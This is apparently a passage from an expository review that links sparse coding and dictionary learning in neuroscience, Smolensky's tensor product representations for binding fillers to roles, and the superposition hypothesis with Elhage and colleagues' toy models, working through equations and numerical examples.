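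Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, considered the implications for V1. Only the elements needed for a given input become active, so a unit's response deviates from a linear function of the image. They suggested that these deviations might explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists had observed in simple cells.

### The same equation in the other direction

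Elhage and colleagues write the activation vector of a layer as **h** = *W***x**, where **x** lists the strengths of the features and the columns of *W* are their directions. This has the same form as Olshausen and Field's equation for an image, but the neurons correspond to a different part of the equation.

In sparse coding, each neuron's activity is the coefficient of one dictionary element, and the image is the weighted sum of the elements. Only a few neurons are active at a time. In Smolensky's terms, the code is local for elements and distributed for images. In the superposition hypothesis, the neurons' activities are themselves the weighted sum. Each neuron helps represent many features, and no unit anywhere in the network needs to correspond to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues treat **x** as the activity of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, which the real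 network noisily simulates.

The two-pixel example also illustrates superposition. For Olshausen and Field, (1, 1) would be the brightness of two pixels, and a network of three units would represent it by switching on the third. Under the superposition hypothesis, (1, 1) would be the activity of two neurons in a layer with three features, and a researcher who recorded it would have to infer which features were present. Sparse coding would attribute it to the third feature, but this could be wrong, because the first two features would produce the same activation vector if both were active with strength 1.

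The reversal also changes what we should expect from a single neuron. Sparse coding predicts selective neurons, and Olshausen and Field took the selectivity of simple cells as evidence for it, whereas superposition predicts polysemantic neurons. Neurons are therefore arranged differently in a sparse code for images than in a network whose activations are in superposition, though the same algorithm applies to both.

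Researchers were already applying sparse coding to representations inside language models before 2022, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In 2015, Faruqui and others applied sparse coding to word vectors and tested the result on people. Participants saw several words that scored highly on one dimension, plus one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with the sparse ones. The test shows that people find the sparse dimensions easier to interpret, but not that any network computes with them.

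### Sparse codes through a bottleneck

Around 2010, Isely, Hillar and Sommer proposed in *Deciphering subsampled data* that some neurons in the brain carry a sparse code and others carry a compressed sum. Their argument starts with the fibres between two brain areas, which are often far fewer than the neurons encoding information in either area. Genes guide the fibres to roughly the right place but are unlikely to specify which fibre connects to which cell. The receiving area therefore gets a compressed signal without information about how the fibres mixed it.

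Isely and colleagues suggested that the fibres connect at random and that the receiving area then learns a sparse dictionary for whatever arrives. Suppose the original signal is **s** = Ψ**a**, where Ψ is a dictionary and **a** is sparse, and the fibres carry **y** = Φ**s**, where Φ is a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. The receiving area learns a dictionary Θ and codes **b** that minimise

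‖**y** − Θ**b**‖² + λ*S*(**b**)

This is Olshausen and Field's objective function, with the fibres' activity in place of the image. The receiving area has no access to **s**, Φ or Ψ. Isely and colleagues state that if learning succeeds, **b** is the same as **a** except for the order and scale of its entries. This result depends on assumptions whose details they left for later work.

They tested this on artificial patches of 256 pixels, each the sum of eight elements from a known dictionary, and compressed each patch into 128 random mixtures of its pixels. With a dictionary of wave patterns, 95.4% of the inferred codes used exactly the same eight elements as the original, and discarding small coefficients raised this to 100%.

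*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) describes results for photographs, which have no known dictionary. The dictionary learned from compressed patches looks like random noise, but correlating each unit's activity with the original patches, roughly as physiologists map a neuron's responses, reveals the familiar Gabor patterns. The units have the same meaning as before compression, even though their incoming weights look meaningless.

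As biological support, Isely and colleagues cite experiments that redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn animals to the auditory thalamus. Cells in the auditory cortex then developed properties typical of visual cortex. Many theories in which the cortex learns from its input would predict this too. Isely and colleagues also predict, more specifically, that neurons projecting locally should fire more sparsely than neurons with long fibres to other areas.

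### When only one dictionary fits

Isely and colleagues' experiments worked, but in principle the receiving area could have found a different dictionary that fitted the fibres' signals equally well. Hillar and Sommer proved conditions under which this cannot happen. Let *A* be a matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns, and let each data point be **y** = *A***a**, where **a** has at most *k* nonzero entries. In the brain proposal, *A* is ΦΨ. The main condition, the *spark condition*, is that no two different vectors **a** with at most *k* nonzero entries give the same **y**. This condition already appears in compressed sensing, where the dictionary is known in advance.

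Given enough suitable data points, any dictionary with *m* columns that reproduces them all using codes with at most *k* nonzero entries must have the same columns as *A*, apart from their order and scale. The data cannot determine the order or scale, because renumbering the columns, or doubling a column and halving its coefficient, leaves every sum unchanged.

The argument is simple when *k* = 1, because every data point is then a multiple of one column. Another dictionary that fits the data must have a column along each of the same lines. The spark condition ensures that no two columns of *A* lie on one line, so a dictionary of the same size must have exactly one column on each. In the two-pixel example, the data points lie on three lines through the origin, in the directions of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, and only one dictionary of three elements fits them. With *k* = 2, any two elements on different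 lines can produce every point in the plane, so infinitely many dictionaries fit the data perfectly.

For larger *k*, the proof compares the subspaces spanned by sets of *k* columns and needs several samples from each set. With 16 features, two active at a time, there are 120 possible pairs, and three random samples from each pair, or 360 in total, are enough. With 256 features and eight active, as in Isely and colleagues' artificial patches, the total is about 3.7 quadrillion. They recovered the elements with vastly fewer, so the theorem gives a sufficient number of samples but not a realistic estimate of how many are needed.

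The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, a known limit on how many features are active, and the right number of columns. Natural images don't meet these conditions, as Isely and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knows the number of features in a language model. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary that fits perfectly is the right one, but not that a learning algorithm will find a dictionary that fits.

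### How close this comes to the 2022 hypothesis

The fibre bundle in the 2010 proposal meets the 2022 definition of superposition. In Isely and colleagues' experiments, 128 fibres carry 256 features. Each feature has its own direction, and the fibres' activity is the sum of the directions of the active features. Each fibre mixes many features, so it is polysemantic. The proposal depends on sparsity for the same reason as the 2022 hypothesis, and it includes a method for recovering the features without knowing their directions.

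It does not anticipate the claim that training leads a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. Its directions are random because the wiring is random, whereas according to the superposition hypothesis they are learned. Elhage and colleagues therefore have to explain which features a network represents and how it arranges them, questions that do not arise for random fibres.

In the brain proposal, compression is also used only for communication between areas. Both areas have neurons that hold the sparse code, and they can compute with it before compression or after recovery. Elhage and colleagues found that, at least in limited cases, a small network can compute with features while they are in superposition. If transformers do this too, they may have no layer where each feature has its own neuron.

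The two also differ in how the compressed signal is read. In Isely and colleagues' model, units in the receiving area inhibit each other over many rounds of inference until they settle on a sparse code. The next layer of a transformer has to use a feature after one weighted sum and one nonlinearity. The two-pixel example shows that a single step can fail where inference succeeds, even when the data determine the dictionary uniquely. It fails there because some dictionary elements are only 45 degrees apart. Units with nearly orthogonal directions inhibit each other very little, so a single step gives nearly the same answer as inference, as long as few features are active at once.

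## Tensor products: binding fillers to roles

The binding problem affects sentences as well as coloured shapes. If the vector for a sentence is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, began as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that the way neural networks represent things makes them inadequate as models of the mind. Fodor (1997) was still arguing that the solution didn't work in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

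### From a sentence to a table of numbers

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In the string "aba", the roles are the first, second and third positions, and their fillers are a, b and a. Because each letter is paired with its position, the order of the pairs doesn't matter, so we can represent the whole set by adding one vector per pair. This requires a way to make a vector for each pair.

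For this, Smolensky uses the *outer product*, the simplest case of the tensor product. Let the filler have a vector **f** with *n* entries and the role a vector **r** with *m* entries. The outer product **f** ⊗ **r** is a table with *n* rows and *m* columns, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is *f*ᵢ*r*ⱼ. A layer needs *nm* units to hold the table, one *binding unit* for each pair of entries. The vector for a structure is the sum over all its pairs:

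**s** = Σₖ **f**ₖ ⊗ **r**ₖ

Take "cat chases mouse", leaving out the verb for now. Let cat be (1, 1, 0) and mouse (0, 1, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0.6, 0.8). There are six binding units, in three rows of two:

| Row | Cat as subject | Mouse as object | Sum: "cat chases mouse" | Sum: "mouse chases cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8 |
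| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences contain the same words and the same roles, but their sums differ in the first and third rows. Adding each role vector to its filler, instead of multiplying them, would make the sentences' representations identical again, because (cat + subject) + (mouse + object) equals (mouse + subject) + (cat + object).

Each binding unit represents a conjunction of a filler feature and a role feature. If one filler unit stands for "furry" and one role unit for "acts on something", the binding unit for that pair is active when something furry acts on something.

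Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that giving every pair its own unrelated vector, such as one for "7 in third position", requires a very large number of separate concepts and does not capture how they are related. Ten thousand words and ten roles make 100,000 pairs, but outer products generate the vectors for all of them from 10,010 word and role vectors. Outer products also preserve similarity, so if cat and mouse have similar vectors, cat-as-subject and mouse-as-subject do too.

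### Two ways to read out a filler

To recover the subject exactly, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. In the example, this *unbinding vector* is (1, −0.75). Its dot products with the three rows of "cat chases mouse" are 1, 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the result is (1, 1, 0), the vector for cat. The unbinding vector for the object role is (0, 1.25), and it gives (0, 1, 1), the vector for mouse.

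Smolensky's Theorem 3.1 states when this is possible. The role vectors in the structure must be *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and each role must have only one filler. Linearly independent vectors always have a *dual basis*, a set of vectors **u**ᵢ such that **r**ᵢ · **u**ᵢ = 1 and **r**ⱼ · **u**ᵢ = 0 for every other role *j*. Unbinding role *i* then gives

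Σⱼ **f**ⱼ (**r**ⱼ · **u**ᵢ) = **f**ᵢ

because every term except the one for role *i* is zero. The theorem places no condition on the fillers, and the roles don't have to be orthogonal. In the example they are only 53 degrees apart, and the readout is still perfect. It is less robust when roles are similar, because the unbinding vectors become longer and magnify any noise in the binding units. The unbinding vectors here have length 1.25, but for two roles of length one that are 10 degrees apart they would have length 5.8.

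Independence also requires at least as many role units as there are roles. The verb in "cat chases mouse" needs a role vector too, and with two role units we might choose (0, 1). The object role is then 0.6 times the subject role plus 0.8 times the verb role. Unbinding the subject requires a vector whose dot products with the verb and object roles are both zero, but the only such vector is (0, 0), whose dot product with the subject role is also zero. Adding a third role unit allows all three role vectors to be independent.

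Smolensky's other procedure, *self-addressing unbinding*, uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. It works for any set of role vectors, but it can let in other fillers. With the subject role (1, 0), the readout from "cat chases mouse" is (1, 1.6, 0.6), which is cat plus 0.6 times mouse. Smolensky calls the relative weight of a wrong filler its *intrusion*, and his Theorem 3.3 gives its size. The intrusion of role *j* into role *i* is

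(**r**ⱼ · **r**ᵢ) / (**r**ᵢ · **r**ᵢ) = cos θ · ‖**r**ⱼ‖ / ‖**r**ᵢ‖

where θ is the angle between the two role vectors. If the roles are orthogonal, there is no intrusion, and the readout is correct apart from its overall scale. If they have equal length, the intrusion is the cosine of the angle.

A moderate intrusion need not cause a mistake if the network can compare the readout with the possible fillers. The readout (1, 1.6, 0.6) has a dot product of 2.6 with cat and 2.2 with mouse, so cat is still the better match. Doubling the length of the object role vector would raise the intrusion to 1.2, and mouse would become the better match for the subject.

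In both procedures, reading out the filler of a known role takes only a weighted sum, so the next layer of a network can do it in one step. Binding is harder because it requires multiplying two activities, and an ordinary unit only adds its weighted inputs. Smolensky therefore used units or connections that multiply. He also noted that the table of binding activities is identical to the weight matrix of a simple associative memory. If a network learns to associate each role with its filler by the Hebb rule, which strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends, its weights are the sum of the same outer products. Retrieving a filler from that memory is the same calculation as self-addressing unbinding.

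We can also unbind in the other direction, using a filler to look up its role. If the filler occurs more than once, the result is the sum of its role vectors. For example, looking up a in "aba" gives the first-position vector plus the third-position vector.

### The choice of roles decides what gets confused

Exact unbinding does not guarantee that a network can keep several structures apart. Smolensky's example is a network that has to hold the strings "ab" and "cd" at the same time. If the roles are positions, the sum is

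**a** ⊗ **r**₁ + **b** ⊗ **r**₂ + **c** ⊗ **r**₁ + **d** ⊗ **r**₂

Superposing "ab" and "cd" produces the same four bindings as superposing "ad" and "cb", so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs, whatever vectors it uses. In both cases, unbinding the first position gives **a** + **c** and unbinding the second gives **b** + **d**, with no record of which letters belong together.

A different choice of roles solves this. Suppose a letter's role is defined by the letter to its right. The string "ab" then becomes a single binding, **a** with the role "followed by b", and "cd" becomes **c** with "followed by d". The strings "ad" and "cb" become **a** with "followed by d" and **c** with "followed by b", so the sum for "ab" and "cd" now differs from the sum for "ad" and "cb". Pairs of letters from a 26-letter alphabet now need 26 neighbour roles instead of two position roles. With one unit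 per letter and one per role, the number of binding units rises from 52 to 676, one for every possible pair of letters.

Neighbour roles can also make different strings indistinguishable. If a letter's role consists of both its neighbours, the strings "aaa" and "aaaa" have the same set of bindings: an a at the beginning, an a between two others and an a at the end. The set lists each binding only once, so the extra a adds nothing. Even so, neighbour roles suit some tasks better. The "-ed" in "weeded", "buzzed" and "bussed" is pronounced differently depending on the last sound of the verb stem, whatever that sound's position in the word. Smolensky gives this as a reason why neighbour roles worked well in a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned English past tenses.

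The eight-unit code for coloured shapes uses "colour" and "shape" as its roles, so it represents a red circle and a blue square the same way as a blue circle and a red square. If the roles are instead circle and square, and the colours are their fillers, the two scenes have different representations: **red** ⊗ **circle** + **blue** ⊗ **square** and **blue** ⊗ **circle** + **red** ⊗ **square**. When each colour and each shape is represented by a single unit, this second scheme is Thorpe's local code, which has sixteen units, one for each combination of colour and shape.

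### Older codes as special cases

Smolensky argued that nearly all earlier ways of representing structures in networks were special cases of the tensor product. They differ mainly in whether they represent each filler and each role with a single unit or with a pattern over several units.

| Type | Fillers | Roles | Networks that Smolensky put here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely local | one unit each | one unit each | the letter input of NETtalk |
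| Semi-local | patterns | one unit each | Hinton's 1981 network for storing facts |
| Fully distributed | patterns | patterns | Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network |

In a purely local code, each binding switches on one binding unit. Smolensky's 1988 paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* lists three drawbacks. A code for four-letter strings needs 4 × 26 = 104 units, of which only four are active at a time. It cannot represent longer strings. Similar letters don't have similar representations, so the network cannot generalise from one to another.

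Giving letters distributed patterns but keeping a separate pool of units for each position produces a semi-local code. Hinton's network stored facts such as has_color(clyde, grey) this way, with one pool for the relation and one for each of the two things it relates. Similar fillers now have similar patterns, but only when they occupy the same role. Each pool behaves like a register in a conventional computer, so the code works without degrading until every pool is in use, and then it can hold no more bindings. With distributed roles, the representation can instead degrade gradually as bindings are added, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation.

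Coarse coding, as described in the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues, can provide distributed roles. One of Smolensky's examples represents the energy of a sound at a series of moments. A peak of activity spread over neighbouring role units represents each moment, and a peak over neighbouring filler units represents each energy level. Nearby moments have similar role vectors because their peaks overlap. The outer product of a role vector and a filler vector is a two-dimensional bump of activity.

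Some networks fit the definition only if part of the tensor product is discarded. David Touretzky and Hinton built a network that stored triples of letters, with each unit responding to many different triples. Smolensky showed that one can obtain their code by forming a three-way tensor product and discarding most of its binding units. Hinton had also suggested in 1981, as an extension he had not implemented, that each unit could represent a conjunction of features of an object, a relation and a role. Units that represent distributed conjunctions therefore predate 1990. Smolensky gave a general definition that covers them and proved when a network can recover what it has stored.

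Tesar and Smolensky (1994), in *Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation*, extended the classification to binding by timing. In a timing scheme for "John gives Mary a book", the units for "book" and "thing given" fire together, in a different time slot from the units for "Mary" and "recipient". Tesar and Smolensky treated the time slot as the role and the sum **book** + **thing given** as its filler. The sum is unambiguous because the slot contains only one such pair. Each unit at each moment then counts as a binding unit, and a network could replace the different moments with different groups of units without changing the structure of the code.

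Their analysis also shows why slots can take fewer activity values. Binding fillers directly to roles takes one value for each combination of filler and role, while slots take the number of slots times the total number of fillers and roles. With 100 roles, 1,000 fillers and 10 slots, direct binding takes 100,000 values and slots take 11,000. This result is about how to describe the codes, so it does not show whether the brain uses timing.

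This definition is so broad that any vector is a tensor product representation with a single role whose vector is the number 1. Saying that a network uses tensor products therefore means little until we specify the roles, the fillers and their vectors.

### Trees and the cost of depth

Smolensky wanted a scheme that could also represent the nested parts of a sentence. In the tree [cat [chases mouse]], cat is the left branch, and the right branch is a smaller tree containing chases and mouse. We can treat each position as a role, so chases has the role "left branch of the right branch" and mouse has the role "right branch of the right branch".

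If all these roles have linearly independent vectors, a single matrix multiplication can extract the whole right branch. The matrix maps the vector for "left branch of the right branch" to the one for "left branch", does the same for every other position inside the right branch, and maps all remaining role vectors to zero. In the example, it removes cat and leaves the tree [chases mouse]. Extracting a left branch works the same way, and joining two trees into a larger one takes two matrix multiplications and an addition. These operations don't depend on which words are in the tree, so they also work for words that the network has never processed in that position.

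The number of positions grows quickly with depth. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, give the number of positions in a tree of depth *D* with *b* branches at each point as

*N* = (*b*ᴰ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1)

and use one role dimension for each. A tree with two branches at each point has 63 positions at depth 5, 2,047 at depth 10 and about 2.1 million at depth 20. The number of binding units is *N* times the length of a filler vector.

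Smolensky also considered applying the scheme to roles that are themselves structures, splitting each into a smaller filler and a smaller role. In the past-tense network, the vowel in "week" has the role "between w and k". That role is itself a binding of w to the role "before k", so the vector for the vowel in its place is **i** ⊗ (**w** ⊗ **k**). *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) describes the result as a tensor of order three, meaning that locating a unit takes three numbers instead of two. If each sound has ten features, the tensor has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 units. Another level of binding could also separate "ab" from "cd" while keeping positions as roles. Each letter would be bound to its position, and the result to a vector for "first string" or "second string".

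Tree positions can be built in the same way from two vectors, one for "left" and one for "right". A position *k* levels down is a tensor product of *k* of these vectors. If each vector has two entries, the position has 2ᵏ entries, and using separate units for each depth gives 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 role dimensions in total. This equals *N* for a binary tree, so recursion reduces the number of vectors the designer has to choose but not the number of units.

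The number of units a tensor product needs depends on the sizes of the filler and role vectors. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), which promotes a rival scheme with a fixed number of dimensions, reports an estimate by the psychologist Gary Marcus that structures five levels deep need about ten million units. Using 100 units for the filler and ten for the role at each level would give that figure. With the minimum of two units per role, the deepest level would need 3,200. The number of units grows exponentially with depth in both cases, but much more slowly with small role vectors.

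Smolensky acknowledged a "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of binding units and said that someone needed to analyse what happens when a network discards some of them. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, report that full tensor products quickly exceed the available memory as trees get deeper. They store a list of the occupied positions and their fillers instead. This saves memory in a computer program, which can skip empty positions, but a neural network layer has all its units whether or not it uses them.

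### What kind of claim it was

Smolensky proposed a general method by which a network could represent structure, but he did not report that trained networks use it. The designer chooses the roles and the vectors, and in the simplest applications also converts each input and output into a tensor product before training. To show the method was viable, Smolensky pointed to a working network, built with Charles Dolan, that matched rules against symbolic structures and carried out the rules.

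Smolensky expected some researchers to object that a network should find its own representations, just as a child learns to represent sentences without instruction. He replied that the learning methods of the time did not seem powerful enough, and that even if they became so, researchers would still need the kind of analysis he was offering to explain how the learned representations worked. Learning methods have since become powerful enough, but his second point still applies to language models, whose representations nobody designed.

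He did allow for learning within the scheme. A network could learn role vectors suited to its task through backpropagation, the standard training method. When there are too many roles for exact unbinding, a simple linear network could find the role vectors that minimise the total readout error. In both cases the designer builds in the outer product, and training only chooses the vectors.

Networks with this built-in structure can generalise well. Soulos and colleagues' 2023 system stores trees as tensor products and learns which tree operations to apply. They trained it on 10,000 examples of converting sentence trees into logical form or back, then tested it on new adjectives and on longer strings of adjectives. It solved all the test cases, while transformers and three other types of network trained on the same examples solved none of those with new adjectives and at most 10% of those with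 longer strings. On a branch-extraction task, their system scored 93–94% and the others 47–74%. The comparison favours their system, because the input already came as a tree and the available operations were close to what the tasks required. It shows that the design is useful for such tasks, but not what a network without that design learns.

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, describe tensor product representations as a proposal for how networks could be designed. They separately hypothesize that standard networks learn such representations through training.

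## The superposition hypothesis and the toy model behind it

The superposition hypothesis is a claim about networks whose storage nobody designed, whereas Smolensky's method is a way for a designer to store structures in a network. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis and trained very small networks, which they called toy models, to find out whether superposition can arise through training.

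### The hypothesis and its parts

In its rough form, the hypothesis says that networks "want to represent more features than they have neurons", and that they use a property of high-dimensional spaces to simulate a larger network. Elhage and colleagues also put it more concretely. Features have almost orthogonal directions in the space of neuron outputs, and when features are sparse, the interference costs less than the extra features are worth. This combines five claims:

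1. An activation vector decomposes into features, and the meaning of each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others.
2. The representation is linear, with one direction for each feature.
3. Features are sparse.
4. The layer represents more features than it has dimensions, on nearly orthogonal directions.
5. Training produces this arrangement because it lowers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

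A network can satisfy some of these claims but not others. The eight-unit code for coloured shapes, for example, satisfies the first two but not the fourth. Elhage and colleagues expect decomposition and linearity to be widespread, and believe only some representations are free of superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* represents feature directions as the columns *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on of a matrix *W*. It says a linear representation has superposition if the *Gram matrix* *W*ᵀ*W*, the table of dot products between all pairs of columns, is not invertible. This happens when at least one column is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky's exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, so roles that allow it are not in superposition by this definition, even if they are only 53 degrees apart.

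A column of zeros also makes the Gram matrix non-invertible, so the definition, taken literally, would include a layer that drops its surplus features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a specified type can recover each feature's value to within a stated error.

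### Three definitions of a feature

The fourth claim requires counting features, and each of the three working definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered makes this difficult.

Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features, but all four are functions of the input. Every weighted sum of neurons is also a function of the input, so even a layer with two neurons would have infinitely many features, and superposition would be trivial.

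The definition of a feature as a property that humans can understand is too narrow, because a model might rely on a property that nobody has recognised yet. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might use an undiscovered chemical pattern.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition works for curve detectors, which appear in many image networks. It is less helpful for a feature that researchers have only observed in superposition, because they would have to know what a larger network would do. Elhage and colleagues also thought that even arbitrarily large networks might keep many features in superposition. Their definition allows this, because it only requires that each feature get its own neuron at some network size.

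The toy model avoids the difficulty because the experimenters choose the features themselves.

### The toy model

The input **x** is a list of *n* feature strengths. Each entry is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

**h** = *W***x**

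**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Column *W*ᵢ is the vector for feature *i*. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the dot product of **h** with each column, so the network reads out each feature along the same direction that it uses to store it. The bias **b** adds a constant to each readout. Training adjusts *W* and **b** to reduce the loss

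*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ determines how much an error on feature *i* counts.

This set-up assumes much of the hypothesis. The experimenters supply sparse features, more of them than the layer has dimensions, and the formula for **h** makes the representation linear. The experiment tests whether training makes the network represent more than *m* of the features. It can't establish whether the information that a language model needs comes as sparse features.

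### Why the linear version keeps only the top features

Without the ReLU, the network is linear, and its loss is approximately

*L* ~ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and it is zero when the directions are orthogonal. Take two equally important features in one dimension, so that *W* is just two numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The loss simplifies to

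1 + (1 − *w*₁² − *w*₂²)²

which is never below 1. Representing only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), already gives a loss of 1. The weights (1, −1), which represent both, give 2. If one feature is more important than the other, the best solution is to give it the whole dimension. The same happens with more features. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, and it keeps the *m* most important ones.

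### What the ReLU and the bias change

The weights (1, −1) place the two features in opposite directions, an arrangement called an *antipodal pair*. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then **h** is 0.8 and the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the negative readout to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. The same is true if only the second feature is active. If both are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, **h** is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, so both outputs are wrong.

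Which solution is better therefore depends on how often both features are active. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*. The average loss of the antipodal pair is *p*²/3. If the network instead represents one feature and always outputs the average value for the other, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. The antipodal pair is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. At *p* = 0.1, the pair's loss is about a ninth of the alternative's. If the second feature has only a tenth of the first one's importance, the threshold falls to 16%.

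For Shi and colleagues, whether one dimension holds two features depends on the decoder. As the two features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

When only one feature is active, opposite directions produce only negative interference, which the ReLU removes. To remove positive interference, the network needs a negative bias. For example, five equally spaced directions in a plane form a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If the vectors have length 1, a feature of strength 1 gives each of its two neighbours a false readout of 0.31. Lengthening the vectors to about 1.2 and adding a bias of −0.45 reduces the false readouts to 0 and keeps the active feature's readout at 1. However, this also shrinks the readouts of weaker features. A feature of strength 0.5 has a readout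 of 0.28, and one below 0.31 has a readout of 0.

Later theory supports this account of the bias. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same formula for features that are either on or off. If the directions have length 1, are evenly spread and sum to zero, the same bias, slightly above −½, works for every feature. Before the bias is added, the output is about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an inactive one. The bias therefore puts the threshold roughly halfway, and the network identifies the active features correctly as long as the interference stays below a half. The theorems don't cover features of varying strength, or whether training finds such directions.

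When too many features are active, different combinations can produce the same vector. Suppose red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours can be active, every vector corresponds to only one mixture.

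### What training produced

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, in orthogonal directions. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important as two antipodal pairs and still left out the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon.

The next experiment used 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. The linear network represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense. As sparsity increased, it began to represent additional features in antipodal pairs, starting with the less important ones, while the most important features still had their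 own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature it represented was in superposition, and the biases were negative. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of the basic results, working from an early draft. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between the regimes look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU.

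Incomplete training can look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a rerun with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions because training had stopped too early. This mistake is easy to miss when most inputs contain almost nothing to learn from.

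### The sudden onset

To study the change from ignoring a feature to superposing it, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension and varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The second feature was missing, in superposition or alone in its dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. The loss calculation above explains why a jump can occur. As the features become sparser, the losses of the two solutions cross, and the best weights switch from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

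In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without the bias. He found that at one of the boundaries the best weights change smoothly instead of jumping. He also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had not considered, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the network confuses the two features. It occurs when both features are important and not very sparse.

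Elhage and colleagues also found an abrupt change in the pentagon. They started with five equal features, each active 5% of the time, and made one rarer. The other four gradually moved towards it until it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. The best solution then became two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature missing.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, some features were represented by vectors of substantial length, while the rest had vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The share of represented features rose smoothly with width until it reached 100%. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

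### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To describe the arrangements, Elhage and colleagues defined the *dimensionality* of a feature, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has *D* = 1. In an antipodal pair the sum is 1 + 1, so each feature has *D* = 1/2.

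They trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and found that the values of *D* clustered at certain fractions, though they had expected *D* to vary smoothly with sparsity. Each fraction corresponded to a regular shape: 3/4 to a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 to a triangle, 1/2 to an antipodal pair, 2/5 to a pentagon and 3/8 to a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions. Larger arrangements often consisted of small shapes at right angles to each other, so features interfered only with others in the same shape.

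Correlations between features changed the arrangement. Features that always occurred together got orthogonal directions where there was room and neighbouring directions where there wasn't. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. If only one coloured shape is present at a time, red and blue never occur together, so they could share a dimension as opposite directions without loss of accuracy.

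Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. The shapes also fit the hypothesis imperfectly. In an antipodal pair, each feature is exactly orthogonal to all the features outside the pair, but it points in the opposite direction to its partner, so the two are not nearly orthogonal. The findings of Guo and colleagues are closer to the fourth claim. They approximated the represented vectors in their much larger networks as random directions with small overlaps, and this predicted the trained networks' behaviour well.

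### Computing in superposition

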